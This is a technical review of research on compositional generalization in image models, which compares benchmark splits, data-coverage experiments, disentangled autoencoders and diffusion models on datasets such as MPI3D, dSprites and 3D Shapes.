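Schott and colleagues' composition scores on the MPI3D photographs reached at most 0.49. Camposampiero and colleagues measured significantly better performance on these photographs, though the scores are in different units and can only be compared loosely. They list classification, data preparation and different models as possible causes of the difference.

Two of these explanations look weak. Their data preparation for MPI3D consists of resizing the images and applying a 0.2-pixel-wide blur, which changes almost nothing. Both papers also tested ResNets and DenseNets, so their choices of models partly overlapped. The photographs do not explain the difference either, since Schott and colleagues obtained similar scores on a rendered copy of the dataset.

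The splits differ far more, though Camposampiero and colleagues do not list this among the possible causes. Schott and colleagues trained on images in which at least one arm joint was in its lowest six positions, so 1,156 of the 1,600 arm poses never appeared in training. At c = 1, Camposampiero and colleagues marked only the last six positions of each joint, and only the 36 poses that combine two marked positions were missing altogether. They also withheld pairings that Schott and colleagues kept, such as the last of the six object colours with either of the last two shapes.

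If all seven factors count, Schott and colleagues' split has an index of c = 6, which should make it easy. Each test image differs from some training image in only one joint, but that joint may be more than 30 steps away, and c counts only whether values match, not how far apart they are. A network trained on two narrow strips of arm poses has to predict most of the space between them, while one trained on the c = 1 split has seen nearly all of that space. This could account for much of the disagreement. Training classifiers on the strips, or regression networks on the c = 1 split, would be a simple test, but neither paper reports one.

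The papers' results on pretraining also conflict. The difference in units matters less here because each paper compares models on a single scale. In Schott and colleagues' composition test on MPI3D, pretraining on ImageNet photographs raised the scores of two networks out of three. In the pair-wise tests on MPI3D, pretraining lowered the accuracy of the 101-layer ResNet from 35% to 16%. The pair-wise tests covered only colour, background, camera height, shape and size, so they did not withhold any arm poses. The pretraining data and the width of the networks also differed, so the choice of held-out images is only one possible reason for the conflicting results. Neither result shows that pretraining generally helps or harms composition on MPI3D.

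### What a paper needs to report

Readers can easily misunderstand a split even when its rules are available. The training sets in Schott and colleagues' benchmark contain about 30% of the images, and only one of the four splits is random, but Uselis and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark as using random samples that cover 70% of all combinations. The mistake may come from swapped headings for training and test shares in a table in the benchmark paper. Camposampiero and colleagues describe their own split inconsistently. They write in the main text that about 60% of attribute pairs are excluded, but in the appendix that about 60% of the images are for training, which is what the thresholds for 3D Shapes produce.

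A paper should therefore list the factors that count towards the task, the exact values it withholds and the pairings that never occur in training, not only a percentage or a value of c. It should compare the result with that from a random split of the same size. It should also report scores for each factor and each withheld pair, which show whether one hard pair, such as shape and size, causes the failure. Finally, it needs to state how it chose checkpoints and handled labels that the image cannot determine.

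Even a well-described split is only one of many possible splits. Camposampiero and colleagues always withheld values at the top of each range, and they note that the size, number and position of the withheld regions could all vary. Withholding a region in the middle of the grid instead would let a model interpolate from both sides. Uselis and colleagues propose stating a rule for which training sets are permissible, and saying that a model generalizes compositionally only if it succeeds whichever of them it is trained on. Researchers can't try every permissible set in a large grid, but they can repeat a test with the withheld region in several places and report the spread of results.

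A few lines would adequately describe Schott and colleagues' composition split on MPI3D: "The training set contains every image in which at least one arm joint is at a position from 0 to 5, which is 27.8% of the dataset. It omits 1,156 of the 1,600 pairings of joint positions and includes all other pairings of factor values."

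## How many combinations a model must see

Networks trained from scratch gain far more from new combinations than from extra images of combinations they have already seen. Uselis and colleagues varied these two quantities separately in their 2025 paper on data scaling.

### A grid with n values and k partners

Their design labels two factors, such as shape and colour, and gives each of them n values. Each value appears in training with k values of the other factor. With n = 4 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

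| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | training | training | test | test |
| Ellipse | test | training | training | test |
| Heart | test | test | training | training |
| Star | training | test | test | training |

If the values are numbered from 0 to n − 1, value i of one factor is paired in training with values i, i + 1, and so on up to i + k − 1 of the other, wrapping back to 0 after n − 1. Training contains nk combinations and the test contains the other n(n − k). Every value is equally common in training, so a failure can't be due to a rare colour or shape. Each combination has many images because unlabelled factors such as position also vary. With eight positions and 12 rotations, the grid above would give 768 training images.

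The network is a 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50), which feeds one set of features to two linear classifiers. Uselis and colleagues trained it on dSprites (hearts only), 3D Shapes and the MPI3D photographs. They also used Coloured MNIST (handwritten digits in different colours), PUG (realistic renderings of animals against various backgrounds) and their own FunnySprites (irregular shapes).

They evaluated the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test combinations, to give the models the best possible chance. Camposampiero and colleagues found that this choice inflates accuracy, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

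### Few combinations, many images

At n = 3 and k = 2, training includes six of the nine combinations. The networks were nearly perfect on those six and much worse on the other three. Uselis and colleagues quote drops of 27% to 95% for this setting. That range evidently leaves out the easier factors, since every dataset had at least one factor with a small drop, from 3% for orientation in FunnySprites to 17% for object hue in 3D Shapes.

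On coloured MNIST, digit recognition fell by about 78%, to roughly 22%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. As with shape and size on dSprites, this suggests that the network treats pairings missing from training as impossible.

The paper's other range, drops of 60% to 80%, comes from an experiment with n = 3 and k = 1. Uselis and colleagues increased the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 on 3D Shapes and coloured MNIST, and used up to 120,000 on dSprites and FunnySprites. The gap remained large on all four datasets, and they conclude that more images of the same combinations are not enough.

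The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. At k = 1, every shape has a single colour, so the two classifiers are trained on identical labels. If they also agree on the test images, at most one of them can be right about each image, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however many images are used.

A smaller experiment on MPI3D avoids this problem. At n = 3 and k = 2, each shape occurs with two colours, so the labels can be told apart. Additional images still did not help. There is a similar hint from FunnySprites. With nearly all combinations in training, a vision transformer trained on 60,000 images scored 66.0% on unseen combinations, and one trained on 120,000 scored 57.3%.

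### More values and more partners

Accuracy improved clearly when training included more combinations. The following results are for unseen combinations, and each network trained on 60,000 images.

| Dataset | n | k | Combinations in training | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 10 | 4 | 40% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 10 | 8 | 80% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
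| FunnySprites | 14 | 13 | 93% | 80.1% | 66.0% |

On coloured MNIST, doubling k raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 points, although it halved the number of images per combination from 1,500 to 750. On FunnySprites, only 14 of 196 combinations were missing, and the ResNet still got about a fifth of its answers wrong. The coverage a network needs evidently depends on how hard the factors are to recognize. (Uselis and colleagues write that the ResNet consistently did better than the transformer, but their own result at k = 4 is an exception.)

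Increasing n also improved accuracy. In one experiment, k was n − 1, so each value lacked only one partner. Coverage therefore rose with n, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of having more values. But accuracy also improved when n increased with k fixed, even though coverage fell.

Coverage alone can be misleading, as results on Coloured MNIST show. With three values and 67% coverage, digit accuracy was about 22%, so even perfect colour accuracy would have brought the average of the two to only about 61%. With ten values and only 40% coverage, the average was 66%, even though a guess is much less likely to be correct among ten options than among three.

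It is unclear why more values help. The correlation between the factors does not weaken as n grows. At k = 2, knowing the colour leaves two possible digits whether there are three digits in total or ten, so colour becomes a more informative shortcut. For factors such as size, a larger n also puts neighbouring values closer together, because Uselis and colleagues spread the values over the whole range, but this can't explain the benefit for digits, which have no such spacing.

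*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar pattern in robots that learn to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. Their success rate on the remaining commands was 85.1% with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but 29% with four, four and three. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands (16 instead of 60), so either could explain the lower success rate.

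### Three phases of representation

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the network's features change as coverage grows. They took 100 images of every combination, including the withheld ones, and measured three properties of the feature vectors.

Decodability is the accuracy of new linear classifiers trained on features from all the combinations. If it is high, the features contain the information, even if the network's original classifiers misclassify unseen combinations.

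Linearity measures how close the features are to a linear factorization. In a perfect one, the vector for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square, so changing red to blue shifts the features by the same amount for every shape. The measure is

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u₁ + u₂)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where f(x) is the feature vector of image x, u₁ and u₂ are the vectors for its two factor values, f̄ is the average feature vector, and the sums run over all images. A score of 1 means that the sums reproduce every feature vector exactly.

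Orthogonality is the average cosine between the vectors for one factor and the vectors for the other. If the vectors are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and a change of colour does not move the features in any direction that encodes shape. Positive and negative cosines cancel in an average, so a low score does not guarantee that every pair is close to perpendicular.

| Combinations in training | Decodability | Structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
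|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | entangled | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | linearity and orthogonality begin to emerge | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, the middle phase starts at 10% and the cosine threshold is 0.2. The boundaries also apply only to the largest grid each dataset allows. A grid with n = 3 and k = 2 has 67% coverage, which would put it in the middle phase, but the networks did far worse than 60% on some of its factors.

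In the middle phase, the features distinguish all the values, but the network still misclassifies many new pairings. Uselis et al. (2025), in *Beyond Decodability*, emphasize that features can contain information without arranging it linearly. Their explanation fits the results, but higher coverage increases both linearity and accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other. The network also reaches 60% to 80% accuracy in the middle phase, so partial success does not require strong linearity.

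Two combinations per value are provably enough if the representation is already linearly factored. The networks in these experiments needed much higher coverage to acquire such a representation.

A network might also have a linear structure only for the combinations it trained on. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests this as one reason networks can have compositional representations and still fail on new combinations. Uselis and colleagues partly guard against this by including withheld combinations in their measurements. But in the third phase, less than a quarter of the combinations are withheld, so a high overall R² could hide a poor fit on them. A separate R² for the withheld combinations would show whether the linear structure extends to them.

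### Object categories and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues had already compared the effects of variety and quantity in training data in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020). They trained convolutional networks (CNNs) to identify an object's category and viewing angle. For example, a network might train on one car model only from the front and another only from the side, then have to recognize the first car from the side.

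Their main datasets form square grids of categories and viewpoints:

| Dataset | Images | Grid | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 × 6 | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | realistic renderings of cars in city streets | 5 × 5 | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position and MNIST-Scale | digits whose position or size serves as the viewpoint | 9 × 9 | 54,000 |

In each grid, they withheld one cell from every row and column and tested every network on those cells. They then built training sets from more and more of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of images constant. On iLab, going from 18 combinations to all 30 available lowers the images per combination from about 3,900 to 2,300. Keeping the test cells fixed is an advantage over the (n, k) design, in which increasing k also changes and shrinks the test set.

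Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially on every dataset, but accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat because the same number of images had to cover more varied views of each object. Madan and colleagues scored each network by the geometric mean of its category and viewpoint accuracies, which is low if either is low.

Adding combinations also tends to add viewpoints close to the withheld ones, which could explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers started with the combinations closest in angle to the withheld ones and added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose.

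Adding images improved accuracy on unseen combinations only up to a point. Each dataset was enlarged to that point, so the results concern the effect of greater variety once more images no longer help.

### Separate networks and specialized neurons

Madan and colleagues also compared a network that uses the same convolutional layers for both tasks with two separate networks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did far better on unseen ones. This held for five convolutional architectures. Networks that split after the first, second or third block of layers performed in between, and accuracy declined as the tasks shared more layers.

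Size did not explain the advantage of separate networks, which have twice as many neurons in total. A pair of narrow separate networks still clearly outperformed a shared network with eight times as many neurons.

Uselis and colleagues considered their shared ResNet a favourable choice because it encourages the two tasks to reuse features. However, the comparison by Madan and colleagues suggests that separate networks work better, as do the results of Camposampiero and colleagues, whose models with a separate network per factor did best. Separate networks might therefore have needed fewer combinations than the shared ResNet.

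To explain the difference, Madan and colleagues looked for neurons that specialize in one task. They recorded each neuron's average activity for every combination and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. For a neuron that responds to category, they calculated three scores:

- Selectivity: S = (a − b) / (a + b), where a is its average activity for its preferred category and b is its average activity for the others.
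- Invariance: I = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred category across viewpoints).
- Specialization: Γ = √(S × I).

Suppose a neuron's activity for a Ford Thunderbird averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1 across viewpoints, while its average for other cars is 0.1. Its selectivity, invariance and specialization are all 0.8. A neuron that responds only to a Thunderbird seen from the front is perfectly selective, but its invariance is 0, so its specialization is 0 too. It would not help recognize the car from the side. The scores for viewpoint neurons swap the roles of car model and viewpoint.

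Median neuron specialization in the last convolutional layer rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks than in shared ones, matching the trends in accuracy. This supports the account that specialization improves generalization, but the experiments did not include altering individual neurons to test whether it is the cause.

Specialized neurons would also produce the linear structure that Uselis and colleagues measured. If some neurons respond only to category and the rest only to viewpoint, a combination's activity pattern is the sum of a category pattern and a viewpoint pattern, and the two are perpendicular. But a representation can be linear without specialized neurons, because the vectors for each factor can be spread across all the neurons.

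### Whether scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) find in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard multilayer perceptrons generalize to new combinations when data and network size increase. This appears to contradict the finding that scale is insufficient.

Their main experiments use artificial functions instead of images. There are M modules, each a matrix of weights Θ, and a task combines up to K of them:

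y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₘΘₘx)

Here x is the input, zₘ is the strength of module m, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and Ω is a final matrix shared by all tasks. The network receives x and a description of the task and must predict y. Modules correspond to factor values, and tasks correspond to combinations of those values. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules.

With these settings, the networks reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00 on withheld tasks for all six ways of describing the task, such as an instruction in words or a few examples. The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

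When Redhardt and colleagues scale the data, they mainly increase the number of distinct tasks. They add modules, combine more of them at once or withhold a smaller share of the combinations, and they draw fresh samples throughout training. Uselis and colleagues found that the same kind of change helps with images. Adding images of the same combinations did not help in their experiments, and Redhardt and colleagues did not test this. The two studies largely agree about data, although they vary different things.

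Redhardt and colleagues also show that some training sets make success impossible. Every module must appear in training, and every group of modules must sometimes appear with modules outside it. Otherwise, different sets of modules could produce the same training data. An (n, k) grid with k = 1 fails the second condition, because each shape and its only colour are isolated from all the others. At k = 2, the pairings form a ring that connects every value. The networks of Uselis and colleagues still failed at n = 3 and k = 2, so connection is not sufficient for images. Modules that were rare in training also reduced performance, while a few very common ones did not.

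The studies disagree on whether larger models generalize better. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently did if they had enough training tasks. Madan and colleagues found that widening the shared network made little difference, and Uselis and colleagues found no overall advantage from transformers of various depths and widths. One possible reason is that a vision network has to infer the factors from pixels, while the perceptrons Redhardt and colleagues used receive a description of the task. However, the perceptrons succeeded even when that description was far from simple.

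Redhardt and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think larger models could help. They prove that a perceptron can approximate any task family of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with M, whereas memorizing every task would require exponential capacity. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether ordinary training is guaranteed to find it. They also write that not every type of scaling works, and the title of their first version, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, was worded more strongly than the current one.

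Evidence from language gives more support to simply adding training data. *-CFQ* (2020) tested systems that translate questions into database queries and found that new combinations remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping. Additional language examples often contain new combinations too, so the effects of quantity and variety are harder to separate than in a grid of images.

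None of this gives a fixed number of combinations that a model must see. If a network needed three quarters of all combinations, ten factors with ten values each would require 7.5 billion. If it needed only three quarters of the possible pairs of values for every two factors, about 140 randomly chosen combinations would be enough, because each one contains 45 pairs. Camposampiero and colleagues' results support the smaller requirement on dSprites and 3D Shapes, but not always on harder datasets.

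## Reconstructing and generating unseen combinations

To draw a square, a generative model has to work out every pixel from the shape, size and position together, whereas a network can name the square's position while ignoring its shape. Drawing from a list of factor values tests whether a model has learned the renderer g, while naming the factors in an image tests whether it has learned the inverse of g. In reconstruction, the model has to redraw a given image, so a bad drawing could come from misreading the original or from failing to draw it.

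Generated images are harder to score than labels because an image can show the wrong shape and still match the target at almost every pixel. For example, if a model should draw a white square 20 pixels wide on a black background of 64 by 64 pixels, but draws a circle of the same width, only about 86 of the 4,096 pixels (2%) are wrong. Researchers therefore inspect the images or train a separate classifier to identify the factors in them.

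### Autoencoders and disentangled codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code, often about ten numbers. For each number it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the model samples the number from that normal distribution. The decoder then turns the code back into an image. Training minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

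The second term is zero for a number whose mean is always 0 and variance is always 1, and such a number carries no information about the image. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A β-VAE has a larger β, which encourages the code to separate the factors but tends to make the reconstructions worse. A related design, FactorVAE, penalizes statistical dependence between the numbers in the code.

Researchers expected a code with a separate number for each factor to make new combinations no harder than familiar ones. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) calls this a reasonable hypothesis with some early experimental support, which later tests did not bear out. (The same work concerns slot autoencoders, which give each object its own code and have a section of their own below.)

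Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can learn disentangled codes from unlabelled images without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. This is because many different codes can explain the same images, as Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*.

For example, suppose a code consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, one for size and one for position. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new numbers, (size + position)/√2 and (position − size)/√2, which are also independent and normally distributed. A decoder that first rotates the code back will draw exactly the same images, so the images alone give no reason to prefer the code that separates size from position. Labels, pairs of related images,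 or an assumption built into the network could provide one.

Locatello and colleagues trained many models and found that the random seed and the settings had more effect on how well a model separated the factors than the choice of method did. So when an ordinary VAE fails on a new combination, its code may never have separated the factors.

### Disentanglement and success on withheld combinations

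In the 2021 study where they named the two recombination tests, Montero and colleagues allowed for this by comparing six autoencoders whose codes ranged from entangled to fairly well disentangled. They added a seventh model with no encoder, whose decoder received the true factor values, so its code was perfectly disentangled. The table shows which combinations they withheld from training.

| Test | dSprites | 3D Shapes | Result |
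|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | ellipses in one corner, within one band of sizes and one of rotations | cylinders of one size and orientation, with all three hues in the upper half of the range | all models succeeded |
| Recombination-to-range | squares in the right half of the image | oblong objects with a hue in the upper half | all models failed |
| Extrapolation | every shape in the right half | floors with a hue in the upper half | all models failed |

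Disentanglement affected how a model failed, but not whether it succeeded. When reconstructing a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in the training data, such as an ellipse. The decoder with perfect codes had a lower reconstruction error than the autoencoders, but it also drew the wrong shape.

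Montero and colleagues conclude that all the models relied on similarity to training images. In the first test, the ellipses missing from the training set occupy one of 243 blocks of the dSprites grid and have close neighbours in that set. In the second, a sixth of the dataset is missing, and the nearest training images on the right show other shapes.

They report very similar results when they withheld either large squares or squares rotated by more than 90 degrees. The rotation result is puzzling because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the autoencoders had already trained on nearly identical images. Only the decoder given perfect codes faced an unfamiliar input.

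Training a model to redraw an image might not be enough to make it learn how factors combine, so the researchers also designed a task that requires this. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to draw the first image with the shape of the second. It learned to do this on familiar combinations, and its code separated the factors well without an extra penalty. However, when the researchers withheld dSprites images with squares on one side, the model's error (the negative log-likelihood of the correct image) was 346 on the withheld combinations and 50 in training. In the recombination-to-element test, the error was 14 on the withheld combination and 37 in training.

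### Failures in both halves

The decoder with perfect codes shows that drawing can fail even when nothing has gone wrong before it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined whether encoders fail too. They used the two-image task again because it produces highly disentangled codes. The model combines the codes z₁ and z₂ of the two images as

z = (1 − c) ⊙ z₁ + c ⊙ z₂

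where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and c is close to 1 for the entries to take from the second image and close to 0 elsewhere.

The withheld combinations were squares in the right half of the image in dSprites, pill-shaped objects with a hue in the upper half of the range in 3D Shapes, and cylinders with the arm's vertical joint in the upper half of its range in MPI3D. The images the models produced usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape.

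The researchers then compared the codes of the withheld images with the expected codes. If an encoder has separated shape from position, the code for a square on the right should combine the usual value for squares with the usual value for the right. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes instead shifted towards those of familiar combinations. On MPI3D, the shift was smaller, but the codes varied more than those of familiar images.

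Two further experiments isolated the encoder. In one, the same encoder networks predicted the factor values without drawing an image, and the errors followed the same pattern. This agrees with the 17-method benchmark, where disentangled encoders had no advantage over ordinary ones. In the other experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the complete dataset, froze its decoder, and trained a new encoder without the withheld combinations. The model still failed, and the failure had to come from the encoder because the decoder had already learned to draw every combination.

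Together, the two studies show that either half can fail when the other has everything it needs.

### How a decoder can misuse perfect codes

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied decoder failure in a task simple enough to analyse in detail. A convolutional network receives the horizontal position x and vertical position y of a soft-edged dot and must draw it. Separate input neurons carry x and y, so the code is perfectly disentangled. The training data include every value of x and every value of y, but no dots in a square region in the middle of the image.

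When asked for a dot in that region, the networks drew several dots. Liang and colleagues found that the output was approximately a sum of memorized images:

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y)

The network was combining training images with the right x and training images with the right y. In effect, it treated two positions as similar if they shared either x or y, whereas the correct dot has to match both.

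The separation between x and y also faded inside the network. Liang and colleagues measured it at each layer as

factorization = 1 − |gₓᵧ| / (gₓₓ + gᵧᵧ)

Here gₓₓ and gᵧᵧ measure how strongly the layer's activity changes when the dot moves horizontally or vertically, and gₓᵧ measures the overlap between those two changes. The score is 1 if the changes are perpendicular and can fall to 0.5 if they are parallel and equally strong. The score declined through the layers, although the task does not require this, because a correctly drawn round dot away from the image's edges would score 1.

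They found two remedies. One was to give every value of x and every value of y its own picture inside the network, as large as the output image. Without further constraints, this network had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on withheld ones. Adding penalties that kept the internal pictures simple and smooth produced stripes, vertical for each x and horizontal for each y, and later layers could then find where the two stripes crossed. The two penalties worked best together. One favoured pictures built from few components and helped only slightly by itself. The other reduced variation along each component and helped much more, but raised the error on familiar positions.

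The other remedy kept the same architecture and added images of stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses in the withheld region, although it had never seen two stripes together. It learned to draw only the intersection when some dots were added to the training data. For images N pixels wide, the number of training images needed for 90% accuracy grew as N³ with dots alone, but only linearly with N when stripes were included.

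It is unclear how far this extends beyond position. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but every picture of a heart shows it at some size. Liang and colleagues call theirs a toy task and do not claim that their approach applies universally.

### Diffusion models and levels of novelty

A conditional diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a description of the desired image. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa et al., 2023) studied such models on a grid of two shapes, two colours and two sizes. On this kind of grid, the distance between a new combination and a training combination is the number of factors that would have to change to turn one into the other.

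The title refers to multiplication because a drawing, like an exact-match prediction, counts as correct only if every factor is right. When the factors are independent, their accuracies multiply. If a model's accuracy on each of three such factors rises from 50% to 90%, the share of correct drawings rises from 12.5% to about 73%. The ability to compose can therefore seem to appear suddenly even when accuracy on each factor improves steadily.

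*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) used the same grid and scoring rule and extended the comparison to other models and datasets. Its two main models, DiT and MaskGIT, are both transformers. DiT is a diffusion model that predicts noise as continuous numbers. MaskGIT represents an image as a grid of tokens, each an entry in a learned codebook. It hides some of the tokens and predicts the codebook entry for each hidden one.

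On 3D Shapes they used ten object hues, three shapes and eight sizes, which make 240 combinations. They marked three hues, the sphere and the two largest sizes, and trained on combinations with at most one marked value. This is the c = 1 rule described earlier. A level-1 combination has two marked values and is one change away from training. A level-2 combination has all three and is two changes away. (The table assumes that their three-digit codes list hue, shape and size in that order, as their description does.)

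| Marked values | Novelty | Combinations | DiT | MaskGIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none or one | in training | 190 | 100% | 94% to 97% |
| hue and size | level 1 | 12 | 100% | 79% |
| hue and shape | level 1 | 18 | 100% | 63% |
| shape and size | level 1 | 14 | 100% | 59% |
| hue, shape and size | level 2 | 6 | 100% | 30% |

The scores come from a classifier that identifies the hue, shape and size in each drawing. It was trained on all the combinations, including the withheld ones, because otherwise it might have misclassified drawings of those combinations. It only picks the closest category, so a score of 100% means that every drawing was recognizable, but some pixels could still be wrong.

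DiT's result shows that a network given exact factor values can learn to draw new pairings of shape and hue. The decoder that Montero and colleagues supplied with perfect codes could not do this on the same dataset. Their network was much simpler, and they withheld half of the hues for one shape instead of three hues in ten. Either difference could explain the different results. Diffusion training alone does not guarantee success, since earlier convolutional diffusion models from Liang's group also drew several dots when asked for one in a withheld region.

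### Continuous targets and complete descriptions

Farid and colleagues varied the features that differ between DiT and MaskGIT one at a time on the two-by-two-by-two grid. Converting images into tokens did not prevent DiT from composing. Hiding parts of the image did not prevent it either, as long as the model predicted continuous values for those parts. Accuracy rose most when MaskGIT predicted continuous values instead of choosing among codebook entries.

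Their closest comparison used two transformers that both draw an image piece by piece in a fixed order. The one that predicted discrete codebook entries scored 87% on familiar combinations and 6% at level 2, while the one that predicted continuous values scored 90% and 47%. Their similar accuracy on familiar combinations makes it unlikely that the discrete model had trained badly. However, the inputs also changed from discrete to continuous along with the outputs, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

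One possible reason is that codebook entries have no order. Narrowly missing the right entry therefore produces the same kind of error as choosing a completely different one, while with continuous targets a near miss produces a smaller error. Farid and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on the gradients during training, but describe it as speculation. In the abstract of the conference version, *What Drives Compositional Generalization*, they wrote that the training objective and the completeness of the description "determine" success. In the revised paper, they changed this to "strongly associated with", which fits the evidence better.

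They also improved MaskGIT, without changing its output, by adding a second objective in which the network predicts its own continuous internal activity for one part of an image from its activity for the rest. Accuracy at level 2 rose but stayed below DiT's. When they switched off the neurons that mattered most for colour in this network, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on combinations that varied in colour and by only 5 on those that varied in shape. Switching off the shape neurons had the reverse effect. In the standard MaskGIT, each of these interventions lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points. Madan and colleagues had found that specialized neurons accompany better generalization, and this experiment adds evidence that networks use such neurons when combining known factors.

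DiT's accuracy also depends on how the image is described. The next table gives its accuracy on the small grid when it received exact factor values, a text description, or text that sometimes omitted a factor during training.

| Description | Familiar | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Text | 74% | 71% | 48% |
| Text with omissions | 77% | 63% | 2% |

Text lowered accuracy on familiar combinations too, so the drop in the second row is not purely a failure to compose. The comparison between the last two rows is clearer because omissions left familiar accuracy almost unchanged but lowered level-2 accuracy from 48% to 2%. In a similar experiment where factor values were sometimes missing, a typical error was a large red triangle in place of a large blue one. If the description omits colour, the model has to infer from the images alone that colour is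 a separate factor, which is close to the problem that Locatello and colleagues proved unsolvable without further assumptions.

Unseen combinations were much harder to generate for photographs of faces than for rendered shapes. Farid and colleagues withheld combinations of gender, smile and hair colour, then found the real photograph most similar to each generated face. For the level-2 combination, the closest photograph had all three attributes right for 27% of DiT's faces and 21% of MaskGIT's. Random matching would score 12.5%, given equal numbers of photographs from each of the eight combinations.

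A realistic image may also combine the factors incorrectly. Wang and colleagues train a diffusion model to mix the codes of two images, using a second network trained to distinguish the mixtures from images based on a single source. In a synthetic test with three known factors, this reduced the mixtures' average squared distance to the data from 7.6 to 4.1, compared with 4.0 for real samples. But the correlation between the learned and true factors rose only from 0.60 to 0.76. A model can therefore produce convincing mixtures even when the parts it recombines don't match the true factors.

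### Factors that share pixels

Montero and colleagues (2022) also found that autoencoders could handle withheld pairings of floor and wall hue in 3D Shapes, and withheld pairings of a salmon background with cylinders and spheres in MPI3D. They call such factors non-interactive because each one determines its own set of pixels. Shape and position are interactive because both affect the same pixels.

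On MPI3D, the test that the models passed and the one they failed withheld similar shares of the images, so the amount of missing data does not explain the difference. The models had no difficulty combining shape with background colour, so being a categorical factor does not by itself make shape hard to recombine. Two autoencoders with more specialized designs, one with separate discrete codes and one with a more flexible structure, also failed when the factors interacted.

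A model can succeed even when factors interact. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions jointly determine its pixels, yet one autoencoder correctly encoded circles in the middle of the image after training only on circles elsewhere. Its decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel, which makes position easier to handle. The same design failed when the researchers trained it on triangles in all positions but squares only outside the middle.

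Non-interactive factors are easier because a decoder can draw one image per factor and add the images together. Addition is not enough for interactive factors, as happened when Liang and colleagues' network was trained on stripes and drew crosses.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, reproduce the difficulty without images. They use the two-image task, but replace each image with a code containing its factor values and add an entry that depends on two factors, such as the sum of size and horizontal position. Suppose the first object has size 0.2 and position 0.3, so its shared entry is 0.5. The second has size 0.9 and position 0.1, so its shared entry is 1.0. Giving the first object the second one's size should produce a shared entry of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Copying the entry from either object gives the wrong answer, so the model has to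 learn how the two factors combine.

Their mechanism represents an object as a sum of labelled properties:

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

Each rⱼ is a vector for a kind of property, such as size, and fⱼ is a vector for its value, such as large. The symbol ⊗ forms the table of all products of their entries. The r vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so multiplying O by the r vector for size returns exactly the value for size. The network can therefore extract one property's value, transform it and attach it to another r vector without changing the rest.

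One layer of this mechanism had a lower error on withheld combinations, such as red squares, than one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network, including when the factors interacted. But the model received factors that were already separated and labelled, and the encoders in the 2022 study failed to obtain such factors from pixels. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz also note that the advantage may not persist in deeper networks.

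Unseen combinations of shape and size might be harder than those of shape and colour because size interacts more with shape. Colour fills a shape without changing its outline, so the same rule works for every shape. Size changes the outline, and enlarging a heart affects different pixels from enlarging a square. A network trained only on small hearts has to infer where the edge of a large one would be.

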